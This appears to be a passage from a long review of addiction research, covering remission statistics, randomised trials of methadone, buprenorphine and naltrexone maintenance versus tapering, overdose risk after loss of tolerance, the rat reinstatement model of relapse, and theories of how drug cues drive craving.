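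Real clinics probably have a similar bias. Heyman notes that people in treatment have more psychiatric disorders besides addiction than other dependent people do, and that in the largest survey no more than 16% of those currently dependent were in treatment. White and Kelly (2026) also write, in *On the need and contents of a specific addiction recovery research agenda*, that studies of patients find severe problems that usually need specialist treatment and abstinence, while studies of the general population find mostly mild or moderate problems that pass without professional help. They warn against applying findings from one group to the other.

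Heilig and colleagues argue that the surveys mislead in the opposite direction, by including people who were never really addicted. They cite a study that interviewed people twice, five years apart, about whether they had ever been alcohol dependent. Anyone who had been dependent by the first interview should still have met that description at the second, even if they had since recovered. Among people recruited from treatment units, the second interview confirmed the diagnosis for about 90% of women and 95% of men. In a community sample, it did so for only about 30% of women and 65% of men.

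This is a serious problem for the surveys, but it does not show that they overstate remission. Counting a heavy-drinking student who was never dependent as a recovered case would inflate the rate, but missing a recovered person who forgot or denied having been dependent would lower it.

The other replies concern people who do not remit. In the largest survey, close to 10% of people with alcohol dependence never remitted, which amounts to more than 1% of the American population. Heyman's curves also leave out opioids. According to Heilig and colleagues, fewer than 30% of surviving opioid users are stably abstinent after 10 to 30 years, and opioid users' long-term death rate is about 15 times that of the general population. Many long follow-ups of opioid users started with people in treatment or custody, so the clinician's illusion may affect the abstinence figure too. But a survey of survivors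 would make opioid addiction look less dangerous than it is, because it would miss the people who died.

The two sides disagree less about the course of addiction than their papers' titles suggest. Heilig and colleagues say that a chronic, relapsing course is "neither necessary nor implied" in calling addiction a brain disease, and Blithikioti and colleagues accept that severe cases can be chronic.

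### Continuing care without a lifelong illness

To decide whether to keep seeing Daniel after discharge, a doctor needs to know whether he is likely to relapse, whether further care would help, and whether she could safely predict that he will manage without it. She does not have to settle whether he has a brain disease.

The clinician's illusion is a reason to offer more care to people who reach a clinic, because they are more likely than other dependent people to have a persistent problem. There is also some experimental evidence that further care helps. In the Guangzhou study, men randomly assigned to support from social workers relapsed about half as often as the others. McLellan and colleagues cite good results among people who keep attending Alcoholics Anonymous, but this is weaker evidence because people who are doing well may be more likely to keep attending. White and McLellan say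 that researchers cannot yet identify which early cases will become chronic.

Judging care by its results during treatment also makes sense, but it requires a comparison group. When blood pressure rises after a patient stops taking tablets, doctors infer that the tablets were working. McLellan and colleagues argue that the same reasoning should apply to addiction. But patients would also relapse after leaving a useless programme, so relapse after discharge cannot by itself show that treatment worked. Researchers must show that patients did better during treatment than similar patients who were not treated.

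None of this requires treatment for life. White and Kelly report considerable evidence that recovery becomes stable after four to five years, although some people relapse after decades. If Daniel stays in recovery that long, occasional check-ups may be enough. Many people who recover on their own will never need a clinic.

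## What happens when opioid medication is stopped

To test what happens when opioid treatment ends, researchers in several trials randomly assigned patients to stay on a medication or come off it. These trials provide the comparison group needed to support the argument for treating addiction like a chronic illness.

Doctors have prescribed methadone for heroin addiction since 1964, but long-term treatment was slow to be accepted. UCSF's *Methadone maintenance found to be more effective in treating heroin addiction* (2000) quotes the researcher Sharon Hall, who said people dislike it because it means "continued provision of an addicting drug". According to *Prior National Drug Abuse Treatment Clinical Trials Network (CTN) opioid use disorder trials*, American treatment long relied on rapid detoxification (getting patients through withdrawal until they are free of opioids), followed by counselling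 and mutual-help groups. Detoxification often goes well, and the difficulty comes afterwards. In one trial covered there, detoxification succeeded for 77% of inpatients given a 13-day course of buprenorphine-naloxone.

### How the medications work

Heroin, fentanyl and painkillers such as oxycodone all act on the mu-opioid receptor, a protein on nerve cells. Activating this receptor relieves pain and produces euphoria, but also slows breathing, which is how overdoses kill. With daily use the body adapts, so the same dose has less effect (tolerance), and the person falls ill with cramps, sweating and anxiety when the drug wears off (withdrawal).

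Nadia, another invented patient, has injected heroin several times a day for six years. Each dose wears off within hours, so she moves between a high and early withdrawal all day. Three medications could help her in different ways.

Methadone is a full agonist, meaning it activates opioid receptors as heroin does, and larger doses have a stronger effect. It acts slowly and lasts about a day, so a steady dose prevents withdrawal without causing a high. It also keeps the patient's tolerance up, so any heroin taken on top feels weaker. A large enough dose of methadone can stop the patient's breathing.

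Buprenorphine is a partial agonist, meaning it activates the opioid receptor only partly. Beyond a certain dose its effect levels off, so an overdose on buprenorphine alone is less likely. It also binds tightly to the receptor, so heroin taken on top of it has little effect. If Nadia takes buprenorphine too soon after heroin, it displaces the heroin from her receptors and activates them less, which can cause sudden withdrawal. She therefore has to wait until withdrawal has begun before taking it. Manufacturers often combine buprenorphine with naloxone, a short-acting drug that blocks the receptor, to discourage people from injecting it.

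Naltrexone is an antagonist. It occupies the opioid receptor without activating it, so heroin has almost no effect. The extended-release version is an injection that lasts about a month. Nadia would have to finish detoxification and go several days without opioids before her first injection, or the drug would bring on severe withdrawal.

| Medication | Withdrawal | Craving | A dose of heroin | When treatment stops |
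|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methadone | Prevents it | Reduces it | Feels weaker | Withdrawal; tolerance falls |
| Buprenorphine | Prevents it, unless started too early | Reduces it | Largely blocked | Withdrawal; tolerance falls |
| Extended-release naltrexone | Does not relieve it | Falls during treatment | Blocked | No withdrawal; tolerance is already low |

### Staying on medication or coming off it

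In *Methadone maintenance vs 180-day psychosocially enriched detoxification for treatment of opioid dependence*, Sees, Delucchi and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 179 adults either to stay on methadone (91 people) or to take it for 120 days and then come off it over 60 days (88 people). The detoxification group also received more therapy than the maintenance group and six months of aftercare. Median time in treatment was 438.5 days in the maintenance group and 174 days in the detoxification group.

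That gap makes maintenance look better than it was, because the detoxification group's methadone ran out on day 180 and these patients then had less reason to keep coming. Heroin use is a fairer comparison, and the maintenance group used less. In both groups, at least half of patients still used some heroin in any given month, though on far fewer days than before treatment. Employment and family life did not differ between the groups.

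The most dramatic result comes from a much smaller Swedish trial, *1-year retention and social function after buprenorphine-assisted relapse prevention treatment* (Kakko, Svanborg and colleagues, 2003). It enrolled 40 people dependent on opioids, most of whom had not been dependent long enough to qualify for methadone under Swedish rules. Half took buprenorphine daily for a year. The others came off it over six days and then took a placebo. Everyone had group therapy, weekly counselling and supervised urine tests three times a week.

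After a year, 75% of the buprenorphine group were still in treatment, compared with none of the placebo group. Markus Heilig, one of the researchers, told HealthDay that methadone studies tended to keep about 50% of patients (*Drug may offer alternative for heroin addicts*). Among those who stayed on buprenorphine, about three quarters of urine samples were negative for the illicit drugs tested.

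Nobody in the buprenorphine group died. Four deaths are usually reported among the 20 people in the placebo group, although BioWorld reported 25% at the time, which would be five. The groups were too small to give precise death rates, but four or five deaths in a year is a terrible outcome for people receiving intensive therapy.

Kakko and colleagues' placebo patients had barely started buprenorphine when it was stopped. In *Adjunctive counseling during brief and extended buprenorphine-naloxone treatment for prescription opioid dependence*, Weiss and colleagues (2011) studied what happened when people stopped taking it after longer treatment. They enrolled 653 patients dependent on prescription opioids and defined success as little or no opioid use.

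All the patients first had two weeks to stabilize on buprenorphine-naloxone, two weeks of falling doses and eight weeks of follow-up. Only 6.6% succeeded. Of the rest, 360 went on to a second round, in which they took the medication for twelve weeks. By the end of that period, 49.2% were doing well. The group then came off the medication over four weeks, and eight weeks later the success rate was 8.6%.

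On the medication, 177 patients were succeeding, but only 31 were at the end, so at least 146 of the 177 had lost their progress within three months. Weiss and colleagues also randomly assigned some patients to extra counselling on top of regular medical appointments, and it made no difference in either round.

A smaller trial in a single primary care clinic had a comparison group that Weiss and colleagues lacked, made up of patients who settled on buprenorphine and then stayed on it. The trial enrolled 113 people dependent on prescription opioids. After six weeks, 57 of them reduced their dose to zero over three weeks, with medicines for withdrawal and an offer of naltrexone afterwards, while the other 56 continued taking buprenorphine.

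| Result over 14 weeks | Came off buprenorphine | Stayed on it |
|---|---|---|
| Urine samples negative for opioids | 35.2% | 53.2% |
| Longest run of abstinence (average) | 2.7 weeks | 5.2 weeks |
| Days of illicit opioid use per week, after the taper | 1.27 | 0.47 |
| Completed the trial | 11% | 66% |

Sixteen people in the taper group went back on buprenorphine because they had relapsed. This probably made the difference in drug use between the groups smaller than it would have been if nobody could restart.

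### Naltrexone and the problem of starting

Naltrexone appeals to people who want treatment without taking an opioid. *Comparative effectiveness of extended-release naltrexone versus buprenorphine-naloxone for opioid relapse prevention (X:BOT)* (Lee, Nunes and colleagues, 2017) compared naltrexone with buprenorphine-naloxone in 570 people, most of whom used heroin, recruited from eight American inpatient detoxification programmes.

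Relapse meant seven consecutive days of use or four consecutive weeks with any use, starting after day 20. A missed urine test counted as use, so people who dropped out usually counted as relapsed. Four missed tests in a row accounted for 63% of relapses.

| | Naltrexone | Buprenorphine-naloxone |
|---|---|---|
| Never started the medication | 28% | 6% |
| Relapsed within 24 weeks, everyone assigned | 65% | 57% |
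| Relapsed within 24 weeks, those who started | 52% | 56% |

Buprenorphine did better overall mostly because 79 patients in the naltrexone group never received an injection. Of those patients, 70 relapsed as soon as the study began counting relapses. Among people who started their assigned medication, the two drugs performed about equally well.

That second comparison is weaker because patients had to go several days without opioids before starting naltrexone, and many could not. Those who could may have been less likely to relapse anyway. Lee and colleagues found the groups similar in age, drug history and other recorded characteristics, but the groups could still have differed in determination or in how bad withdrawal was. Craving was lower on naltrexone at first and about equal by week 24, but this comparison has the same weakness.

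The share of patients who started naltrexone ranged from 52% to 95% across programmes, and was highest in a long-stay programme that gave no opioids during detoxification. *High induction rate onto extended-release naltrexone for people with opioid use disorder*, a Norwegian study, reports that 82% of 129 people with recent opioid use started it, nearly all as inpatients. Patients who can get an inpatient bed for long enough therefore have a better chance of starting naltrexone than those who have to detoxify at home.

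### Why relapse after detoxification is so dangerous

After six years of heroin, Nadia injects an amount that could have killed her when she started. Tolerance protects her, but it fades over days and weeks without opioids. If she leaves a detoxification programme after a month and relapses, she is likely to use the amount she remembers. Her memory of the dose hasn't changed, but her body's ability to survive it has. (Tolerance also depends partly on the place where a person usually takes the drug.)

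In a 2003 BMJ study, Strang and colleagues followed 137 patients after inpatient treatment for opioid addiction. Three died of overdoses within four months. All three were among the 37 who had completed the whole programme, and none of the 43 who had failed to finish detoxification died. Loss of tolerance is a plausible reason why the deaths occurred among the patients who would be expected to do best, but three deaths are too few to estimate a risk.

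Methadone and buprenorphine limit the loss of opioid tolerance. Naltrexone doesn't, but it blocks heroin's effects while it is active. In Lee and colleagues' trial, 23 people had 28 overdoses, five of them fatal. Among people who had started one of the trial's medications, the earliest overdose came 25 days after the last dose, and most came months after it. Lee and colleagues say this timing makes it hard to connect the overdoses with the medications, but it fits the idea that people were safer while taking them.

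The same danger appears in death rates from larger studies. In a 2017 BMJ review, Sordo and colleagues pooled 19 cohorts that together included more than 120,000 people treated with methadone and almost 16,000 treated with buprenorphine.

| Deaths per 1,000 people per year | In treatment | Out of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Methadone, all causes | 11.3 | 36.1 |
| Methadone, overdose | 2.6 | 12.7 |
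| Buprenorphine, all causes | 4.3 | 9.5 |
| Buprenorphine, overdose | 1.4 | 4.6 |

Overdose deaths were therefore about five times as common off methadone as on it, and about three times as common off buprenorphine as on it. But the death rate on methadone was much higher in the first four weeks of treatment than later, probably because doctors were still building up the dose and patients may still have been using heroin.

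Readers can't tell from the table which medication is safer, because doctors choose different medications for different patients. *Methadone initiation linked to lower mortality compared to buprenorphine-naloxone after opioid overdose* (Li, 2026) summarises a newer study that compares the two more directly, though still without randomisation, in people who had recently survived an overdose. Those who started methadone were less likely to die over the following year and stayed in treatment longer than those who started buprenorphine-naloxone, but they had a higher risk of overdose during treatment. Methadone may be riskier to take but easier to stay on. If so, the lower death rate would come partly from patients spending less time without the protection of treatment.

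### Fentanyl and long-acting injections

Fentanyl has made a misjudged dose more dangerous because it is far stronger than heroin by weight, and someone buying it illegally can't know how much a bag contains. According to 2 Minute Medicine, people exposed to fentanyl are also less likely to start treatment with buprenorphine and to stay on it.

*Emergency department-initiated buprenorphine for opioid use disorder* (D'Onofrio, Herring and colleagues, 2026) found that buprenorphine rarely brought on withdrawal, even though many of the patients had fentanyl in their systems. This eases a fear about giving buprenorphine to people who use fentanyl. The study compared a seven-day buprenorphine injection with the usual form taken under the tongue. The injection did not get more people into treatment by day seven, but those who received it used illicit opioids on fewer days that week.

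Injections may help more over longer periods. Nadia decides every morning whether to continue with daily tablets or films, but an injection keeps her on the medication for a week or a month, even if she misses an appointment or has a bad weekend. *Comparison of Treatment Retention of Adults With Opioid Addiction* describes a trial with 52 people leaving jail, a time when tolerance is often low. Eight weeks later, 69% of those offered the injection were still on some form of buprenorphine, compared with 35% of those offered the daily version. The trial was small, and its retention results don't show whether injections prevent deaths.

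Opioid overdose deaths in the United States have fallen sharply since 2023, and it is unclear how much treatment contributed. Brown University's *Fewer overdoses, not increased naloxone use, may help explain decline* (2026) describes a study in which the use of naloxone, which reverses overdoses, did not rise relative to the number of overdoses, although many people credit it with the decline. The national death rate is also a poor guide to the risk for someone who has just lost their tolerance.

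### What the medication was doing

There are three main explanations for why people do worse after they stop:

- **A persisting disposition.** The medication was holding back a lasting tendency to use opioids, which shows itself again when treatment ends.
- **New withdrawal.** Coming off the medication makes people ill, and they use opioids to feel better.
- **Different people.** Those who stop were already at higher risk and would have done worse anyway.

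Chance decided who came off the medication in the methadone trial, the Swedish trial and the primary care trial, so differences between patients can't be the main explanation for those results. Weiss and colleagues' second round is less decisive because nobody stayed on buprenorphine for comparison, although everyone tapered on schedule, so the patients who stopped were not a self-selected group. Some would probably have dropped out or relapsed even without the taper, as many did in Lee and colleagues' trial, but this seems unlikely to explain a fall from 49% to 9%.

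Differences between people still make the death rates hard to interpret. Someone may leave treatment because they have already gone back to heroin, in which case the relapse caused the stopping. Bias can also make treatment look worse than it is. In the Edinburgh cohort, Xia and colleagues found that people who spent more of their time on substitution treatment (mostly methadone) tended to relapse to injecting faster than people who spent less, probably because doctors prescribed it to those at highest risk. When Xia and colleagues compared the same person on and off treatment, the hazard of relapse was 19% lower on treatment, but that difference could have been due to chance.

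The four taper and detoxification trials cannot rule out withdrawal as a cause of relapse, because the people who came off medication were physically dependent on opioids. Some evidence suggests that withdrawal contributes. The Hospitalist reports that Sigmon and colleagues randomly assigned 70 people to come off buprenorphine over one, two or four weeks, and the four-week taper worked best.

Trials with people who had already detoxified are more informative. HealthDay describes one by Schottenfeld and colleagues, who randomly assigned 126 detoxified heroin users in Malaysia to buprenorphine, naltrexone or placebo, all with counselling. The buprenorphine group stayed abstinent longer and took longer to relapse than the other two groups. The placebo group had no medication to withdraw from, so new withdrawal can't explain why they did worse.

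Naltrexone provides a similar test, since it neither relieves withdrawal nor causes it in people who have finished detoxification. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier trial among people with criminal convictions or charges in which naltrexone cut the odds of relapse by more than half compared with the usual treatment. Relief of withdrawal can't easily explain that benefit. It could still explain part of the Malaysian result, because milder withdrawal symptoms such as poor sleep and low mood can last for months after detoxification, and buprenorphine may also relieve those.

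A persisting disposition therefore best explains much of the relapse after stopping medication, though withdrawal also contributes. But the trials don't show what the disposition consists of. It could be learned responses to drug cues, lasting changes in the brain, or the same unemployment and friends as before. The medication only partly suppresses it, as continuing heroin use among methadone patients shows.

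The trials also don't show how long the disposition lasts. They ended treatment after a few days to six months, so they are a poor guide for someone who has been stable on buprenorphine for five years. Bozinoff, Men and colleagues (2022), in *Prescribing Characteristics Associated With Opioid Overdose Following Buprenorphine Taper*, followed 5,774 people who were coming off it. Overdoses were less common among those who had waited at least a year before starting to taper, and among those who reduced their dose by no more than 4 mg a month. The extra time may have protected them, or people who stayed in treatment for a year may have been at lower risk from the start.

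Shulman, Provost and colleagues (2024), in *Discontinuation of medication treatment for opioid use disorder after a successful course*, describe a trial for patients who want to stop medication and have been stable for at least a year on buprenorphine or six months on naltrexone. The researchers follow them for up to 96 weeks. They randomly assign some people to a recovery app and, among those taking buprenorphine under the tongue, compare two ways of tapering. Nobody is randomly assigned to stay on medication, so the results will be more useful for deciding how to stop than whether to stop. The results on stopping do not seem to be out yet. Fagan (2026), in *Discontinuation of Buprenorphine for Opioid Use Disorder*, recommends flexible tapers and planning for overdose, and suggests that some patients may do better to stay on a lower dose than to stop completely.

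## The rat model of relapse

Researchers study relapse in rats because they can't get people addicted to heroin and then tempt them back to it under controlled conditions. Much of what is known about the brain mechanisms of relapse comes from one type of experiment, in which a rat learns to press a lever for a drug, stops pressing once the drug stops coming, and starts again after some trigger.

Harriet de Wit and Jane Stewart published a rat model of relapse for cocaine in 1981 and one for heroin in 1983. After the rats' lever pressing had faded, the researchers injected a drug to see whether the pressing would resume. Later researchers used the same method with different triggers. In 1995, Shaham and Stewart used mild electric shocks to the feet, and in 2002, Crombag and Shaham returned rats to the chamber where they had first taken the drug.

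### The standard experiment

The researcher first surgically places a catheter (a thin tube) in the rat's jugular vein and lets the animal recover, as *Orexin Receptor Targets for Anti-Relapse Medication Development in Drug Addiction* describes. The rat then has a daily session in a chamber with two levers. Pressing the active lever starts a pump that sends a dose of the drug into the vein, while a tone sounds and a light comes on. Pressing the inactive lever has no effect.

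Training continues until the rat takes a steady amount of the drug each day. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* (Kuhn, Kalivas and Bobadilla, 2019) reports that rats with long daily access increase their intake more than rats with short access, and that they press the lever more when given a dose of the drug later.

Next comes extinction, usually without the tone and light, until the rat has almost stopped pressing. On the test day, the researcher provides one provocation and counts the presses. Pressing still earns no drug, so the count measures how hard the rat looks for the drug, not how much it takes. These invented figures show how the scoring works:

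| One-hour session | Active lever | Inactive lever |
|---|---|---|
| Last day of training, cocaine available | 30 | 4 |
| First day of extinction | 85 | 9 |
| Last day of extinction | 10 | 4 |
| Test after an injection of salt water | 11 | 4 |
| Test after a small dose of cocaine | 48 | 6 |
| Test with the tone and light after each press | 55 | 5 |
| Test after a mild footshock | 40 | 5 |
| Test in the old chamber, after extinction in a different one | 37 | 4 |
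| Test after a different stimulant | 46 | 41 |

The salt water injection controls for the effect of being injected. The small dose of cocaine raised active presses from 11 to 48 and left inactive presses almost unchanged, so it reinstated drug seeking. The other stimulant produced nearly as many active presses, but the rats pressed the inactive lever just as often, which suggests that they were only restless. To test a medicine, the researcher gives it before the cocaine and checks whether active presses fall from 48 back towards 11.

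Experimental procedures vary considerably. In *Metabolomics analysis of serum in a rat heroin self-administration model*, rats had nine training sessions and 14 sessions of abstinence, and a dose of heroin then brought their responses back above one hundred. *Impaired decision making following escalation of cocaine self‐administration predicts vulnerability to relapse* fitted extinction and the relapse tests into one session of three and a half hours. After 90 minutes of extinction, rats had four half-hour tests in a fixed order: a free presentation of the cue, cues earned by pressing, a footshock and an infusion of cocaine. This saves time but makes the triggers hard to compare, because the rats had already spent three hours pressing for no drug before they received cocaine.

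### Discrete cues, discriminative cues and contexts

"Cue" covers several arrangements in these experiments:

| | In the rat's chamber | In Daniel's life |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete cue: arrives with the drug | The tone and light that accompany each infusion | The click of a bottle cap |
| Discriminative cue: signals that the drug is available | A lamp lit only in sessions when pressing works | The "open" sign outside the bar |
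| Context: present throughout | The chamber's walls, floor and smell | The bar itself |

Discrete and discriminative cues model different parts of relapse. Grimm, Kruzich and See reported in 2000 that a discrete cue revived cocaine seeking only if the rats could produce it by pressing. The tone may therefore act partly as a small reward, so a rat that presses 55 times may want the tone as well as the cocaine. A discriminative cue comes on before the rat has done anything, which makes it a better model of what starts a search for the drug. The sign could have drawn Daniel into the bar, whereas he hears the click of the bottle cap only after ordering, when it can help to keep him drinking.

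A context differs from both because it is present whether or not the rat presses the lever and whether or not the drug is available. Addiction researchers often call its effect context-induced reinstatement, another name for renewal.

### Abstinence without extinction

Because most patients, like Daniel, never go through extinction, several versions of the experiment replace it with some form of abstinence.

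The simplest method is forced abstinence. The rat stays in its home cage for days or weeks, then returns to the chamber, where pressing no longer delivers the drug. This resembles a residential programme or a prison sentence, and researchers use it to study how the response to drug cues changes over time. Fuchs and colleagues found in 2006 that cocaine seeking depended on different brain regions after extinction than after abstinence alone. A medicine that works in rats after extinction might therefore not act on the relevant circuit in someone like Daniel.

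A rat in its home cage cannot take the drug, but many people abstain while they could easily buy more. To imitate this kind of abstinence, some researchers leave the drug available and punish the rat for taking it, usually with a shock after some of its lever presses. Most rats cut down or stop, and the researchers then test what brings the pressing back.

Rats differ in how much punishment they tolerate, and some laboratories use this to pick out the animals most like addicted people. *From concepts to treatment* describes a method with three criteria: how hard a rat works for the drug, how long it keeps seeking the drug when none is available, and how persistently it continues despite punishment. Only rats in the top third on all three count as vulnerable to addiction. This punishment differs from the consequences that persuade people to stop, because a rat gets a shock within moments of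 pressing the lever, while a person who drinks might lose their job months later or not at all.

In the third version, the rat gives up the drug for something it prefers. Venniro, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, let rats choose between a lever that delivered a drug and one that opened a door to another rat. The rats consistently chose company over heroin or methamphetamine, regardless of their sex, the size of the dose, whether they normally lived alone, or how addicted they seemed on tests based on diagnostic criteria. In rats that abstained this way, methamphetamine seeking did not increase over time as it usually does. The protection weakened when the researchers delayed the social reward or punished the rats for choosing it.

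The result is striking because earlier experiments usually gave rats nothing to do but take the drug. But the rats' choice was simpler than Daniel's, because they could have either the drug or a companion, whereas his friend came with a beer. The experiment suggests that company can compete with a drug when the two are separate, but it doesn't show what happens when the company is also drinking.

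### Does it model relapse?

The rat model's validity can be judged by whether it looks like relapse, whether it works through the same mechanisms, or whether it identifies medicines that help patients. Katz and Higgins examined all three in 2003 and found the most support for the first. Epstein and colleagues defended the model in 2006, with reservations.

Katz and Higgins accepted that a rat returning to the lever looks reasonably like a person returning to a drug, but not that it models craving, because lever presses do not show that the rat feels desire. There is also good reason to think the drug-taking stage resembles human use. The National Academies note that animals generally work for the drugs that people abuse, such as cocaine, heroin, nicotine and alcohol, and avoid those that people avoid, such as antipsychotics.

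The test stage is less lifelike. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Retrieval-Extinction Procedures in Preventing Relapse* points out that human relapse involves getting the drug, while a rat in a reinstatement test gets no drug when it presses the lever. The test is therefore like watching Daniel only until he walks into the bar, and it cannot show whether one beer leads to a month of drinking. The priming dose is also unrealistic because the researcher injects the rat, whereas Daniel bought his own beer, so it can show what a first dose does but not why anyone takes it.

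Broadly the same events provoke reinstatement in rats as people blame for relapse: a small dose of the drug, cues and stress. Epstein and colleagues saw this as support for the model. But similar triggers can act through different processes, and even in rats the brain events behind reinstatement differ between a drug dose, a cue and a stressor. Katz and Higgins saw enough mismatches between the laboratory and the clinic to doubt that the mechanisms were the same. Epstein and colleagues agreed that this was unproven, but argued that critics had overstated some of the objections.

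For patients, the rat model's most important use is predicting which medicines work. In 2003, Katz and Higgins found that evidence from treatment studies did not support the model. In 2006, Epstein and colleagues considered it promising for heroin, nicotine and alcohol. They thought nobody had yet tested it properly for cocaine, mainly because clinical trials had measured whether current users cut down rather than whether people who had quit relapsed.

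### Two medicines

Researchers later tested lorcaserin, which American regulators had already approved for weight loss, against cocaine use. The drug activates a serotonin receptor called 5-HT2C, which in turn reduces dopamine activity. In *The 5-HT(2C) receptor agonist lorcaserin reduces cocaine self-administration, reinstatement of cocaine-seeking* (2016), rats given lorcaserin took less cocaine. They also pressed less after a dose of cocaine, its cues or both, which would normally have revived their pressing. NIDA (2020), the American government's drug research institute, reported similar results in rhesus monkeys that had learned to take cocaine or heroin.

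The clinical trial clearly failed. In *Results of a randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial of lorcaserin*, McCann, Chen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 242 people at 12 sites to lorcaserin or placebo for 12 weeks. Success meant no cocaine use in the last three weeks, confirmed by urine tests.

| | Lorcaserin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Abstinent, everyone randomised | 2.5% of 118 | 5.6% of 124 |
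| Abstinent, main analysis group | 1.1% of 91 | 4.3% of 92 |

The main analysis group consisted of people who had used cocaine often and taken their capsules reliably during a trial week. Only one of them succeeded on lorcaserin and four on placebo, too few to show that lorcaserin did harm. People who skipped their capsules do not explain the failure either, because the lorcaserin group lost more weight than the placebo group. Craving fell equally little in both groups, by about 3.5 points on an 80-point scale, according to Recovery Research Institute's *Can a weight loss medication help with cocaine use disorder?*

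The trial is weaker evidence against the reinstatement test than it first appears. About 87% of participants tested positive for cocaine at the start, so most were being asked to stop using the drug rather than to avoid relapse after stopping. Epstein and colleagues had complained about this mismatch. The trial is more direct evidence against the other finding in rats, that lorcaserin reduces cocaine taking.

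Experiments that offered a choice also gave warning signs. When rhesus monkeys could work for either cocaine or food, a week of lorcaserin did not reduce the share of choices that went to cocaine, and higher doses made the monkeys respond more slowly in general. A medicine that makes an animal press less for everything will also lower its score in a reinstatement test. In people, *Safety and Preliminary Efficacy of Lorcaserin for Cocaine Use Disorder* found that lorcaserin reduced craving but made participants choose cocaine over money more often. The Recovery Research Institute writes that choice experiments have typically predicted which medicines would fail in trials, but that researchers don't always run them.

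Naltrexone, the opioid blocker, has a better record with alcohol. Doctors prescribe it for alcohol dependence, and *Translational opportunities in animal and human models to study alcohol use disorder* (Nieto, Grodin and colleagues, 2021) reports that it reduces drinking in rodents that can choose between alcohol and water. It also reduces the return of alcohol seeking after rats receive a small dose of alcohol. Naltrexone has therefore shown benefits in both rats and people, but researchers did not discover its benefit through the reinstatement test. Clinical trials had already shown a benefit in 1992, and the rat study of reinstatement appeared in 1999. A better test of the model would be whether a medicine chosen for its effect on reinstatement then prevents relapse in people who have stopped.

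### Starting from treatments that work

Some of the scientists who developed these methods share the disappointment. Venniro was also the first author of *Improving translation of animal models of addiction and relapse by reverse translation* (2020), which acknowledges that a better understanding of brain mechanisms has not improved addiction treatment. The paper proposes working in the opposite direction, by taking treatments that already help people and building versions of them for rats. It names three:

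- Opioid agonist maintenance, meaning long-term methadone or buprenorphine.
- Contingency management, which rewards patients for abstaining, for example with vouchers for drug-free urine samples.
- The community-reinforcement approach, which helps patients find work, relationships and pastimes that compete with drug use.

With a rat model of maintenance treatment, researchers could look for what still drives drug seeking in a medicated animal and test an additional medicine against it. Such research would be closer to what a doctor needs for Nadia, who might keep using some heroin while taking methadone. Venniro's social-choice experiment already partly resembles community reinforcement.

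Reverse translation is a sensible response to the record, but success in copying a known treatment would prove little. If researchers design an experiment so that social contact competes with heroin, and it does, they have only reproduced what they built into the design. The approach will have proved useful when it leads to a new treatment that works in patients. Nieto and colleagues were cautious about the related experiments on voluntary abstinence from alcohol, writing that their usefulness in animals "remains to be seen".

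The dispute over animal models was still open in 2026. *Bridging the gap between animal models and human addiction*, an editorial published that June (Campanella and Quertemont, 2026), quotes one side's verdict that animal models "have not served us well" and the other side's hope that work on brain circuits will yet produce treatments. *Translational medications development for methamphetamine use disorder*, a systematic review from the same year, finds that animal experiments measuring drug taking agree moderately well with results in patients, though less well than laboratory studies of people do. The review separates these experiments from tests of drug seeking, such as reinstatement, so this finding does not cover them.

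Most of the animal studies in *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, a review published in May 2026, used only males, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to females of any species. This weakness would be fairly easy to fix. Other researchers are trying to make the human experiments more like the animal ones. Campanella and Quertemont describe a pilot study by Cofresi and Aponte Zabala that adapted a conditioning method from animal research on alcohol for people. Participants learned new alcohol cues, which gave researchers a complete record of how each cue got its meaning. They normally have such a record only with rats.

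## Drug cues, craving and use without craving

Psychologists broadly agree that the click of a bottle cap affects Daniel because beer has followed it for twenty years. They disagree about what the click now triggers in him and how closely his craving is related to whether he drinks.

### What a cue sets off

In 1948, Abraham Wikler suggested that cues bring on withdrawal. Nadia has often waited for her dealer on the same corner, sweating and cramping because her last dose had worn off. On Wikler's account, the corner alone can eventually make her feel ill, even after months without heroin, and she uses again to get relief. In Shepard Siegel's later variant, the cue comes just before the drug, and the body responds to the cue by counteracting the drug's expected effects. This response weakens the effect of heroin if she takes it, which would explain why tolerance depends partly on place, and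 feels like withdrawal if she doesn't.

Jane Stewart, Harriet de Wit and Roelof Eikelboom argued almost the reverse in 1984. They thought a cue produces a faint version of the drug's own effects, which makes the person want more of the drug. Conklin and Tiffany (2002) give the example of a smoker. Nicotine raises his heart rate, makes him sweat more and lowers his body temperature. After enough cigarettes, the places where he smokes produce reactions too. If Stewart and her colleagues are right, those reactions should resemble the effects of nicotine.

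In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge (2024) explain the power of cues without relying on either relief or pleasure. They distinguish wanting, the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure of getting it. They argue that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, drives wanting but not liking. A cue that triggers wanting has what they call incentive salience. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly, so cues trigger more and more wanting, even if the drug gives no more pleasure than before. This sensitivity can last for months or years after the person stops using.

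The distinction came from experiments on taste. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as babies do. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that had lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when an experimenter put a sweet solution in their mouths. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food harder without appearing to enjoy it more. People with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, also give normal ratings to milkshakes.

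| Account | What a cue produces | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned withdrawal | Discomfort | A small dose should reduce desire, because it brings relief |
| Conditioned drug-like effects | A faint version of the drug's effects | The body should react to the cue as it does to the drug |
| Incentive salience | A pull towards the drug | Wanting can grow while liking stays the same or falls, and can act without conscious craving |

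In the rat experiments on relapse, a small dose of a drug revives drug seeking instead of satisfying it, which is evidence against withdrawal as a complete explanation. Robinson and Berridge add that people become addicted to cocaine even though it causes fairly mild withdrawal. Their objection that people relapse months after detoxification is weaker, because Wikler's account can explain such relapses. They accept that many people take drugs to escape withdrawal, and suggest that withdrawal may also intensify wanting.

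### Measuring cue reactivity

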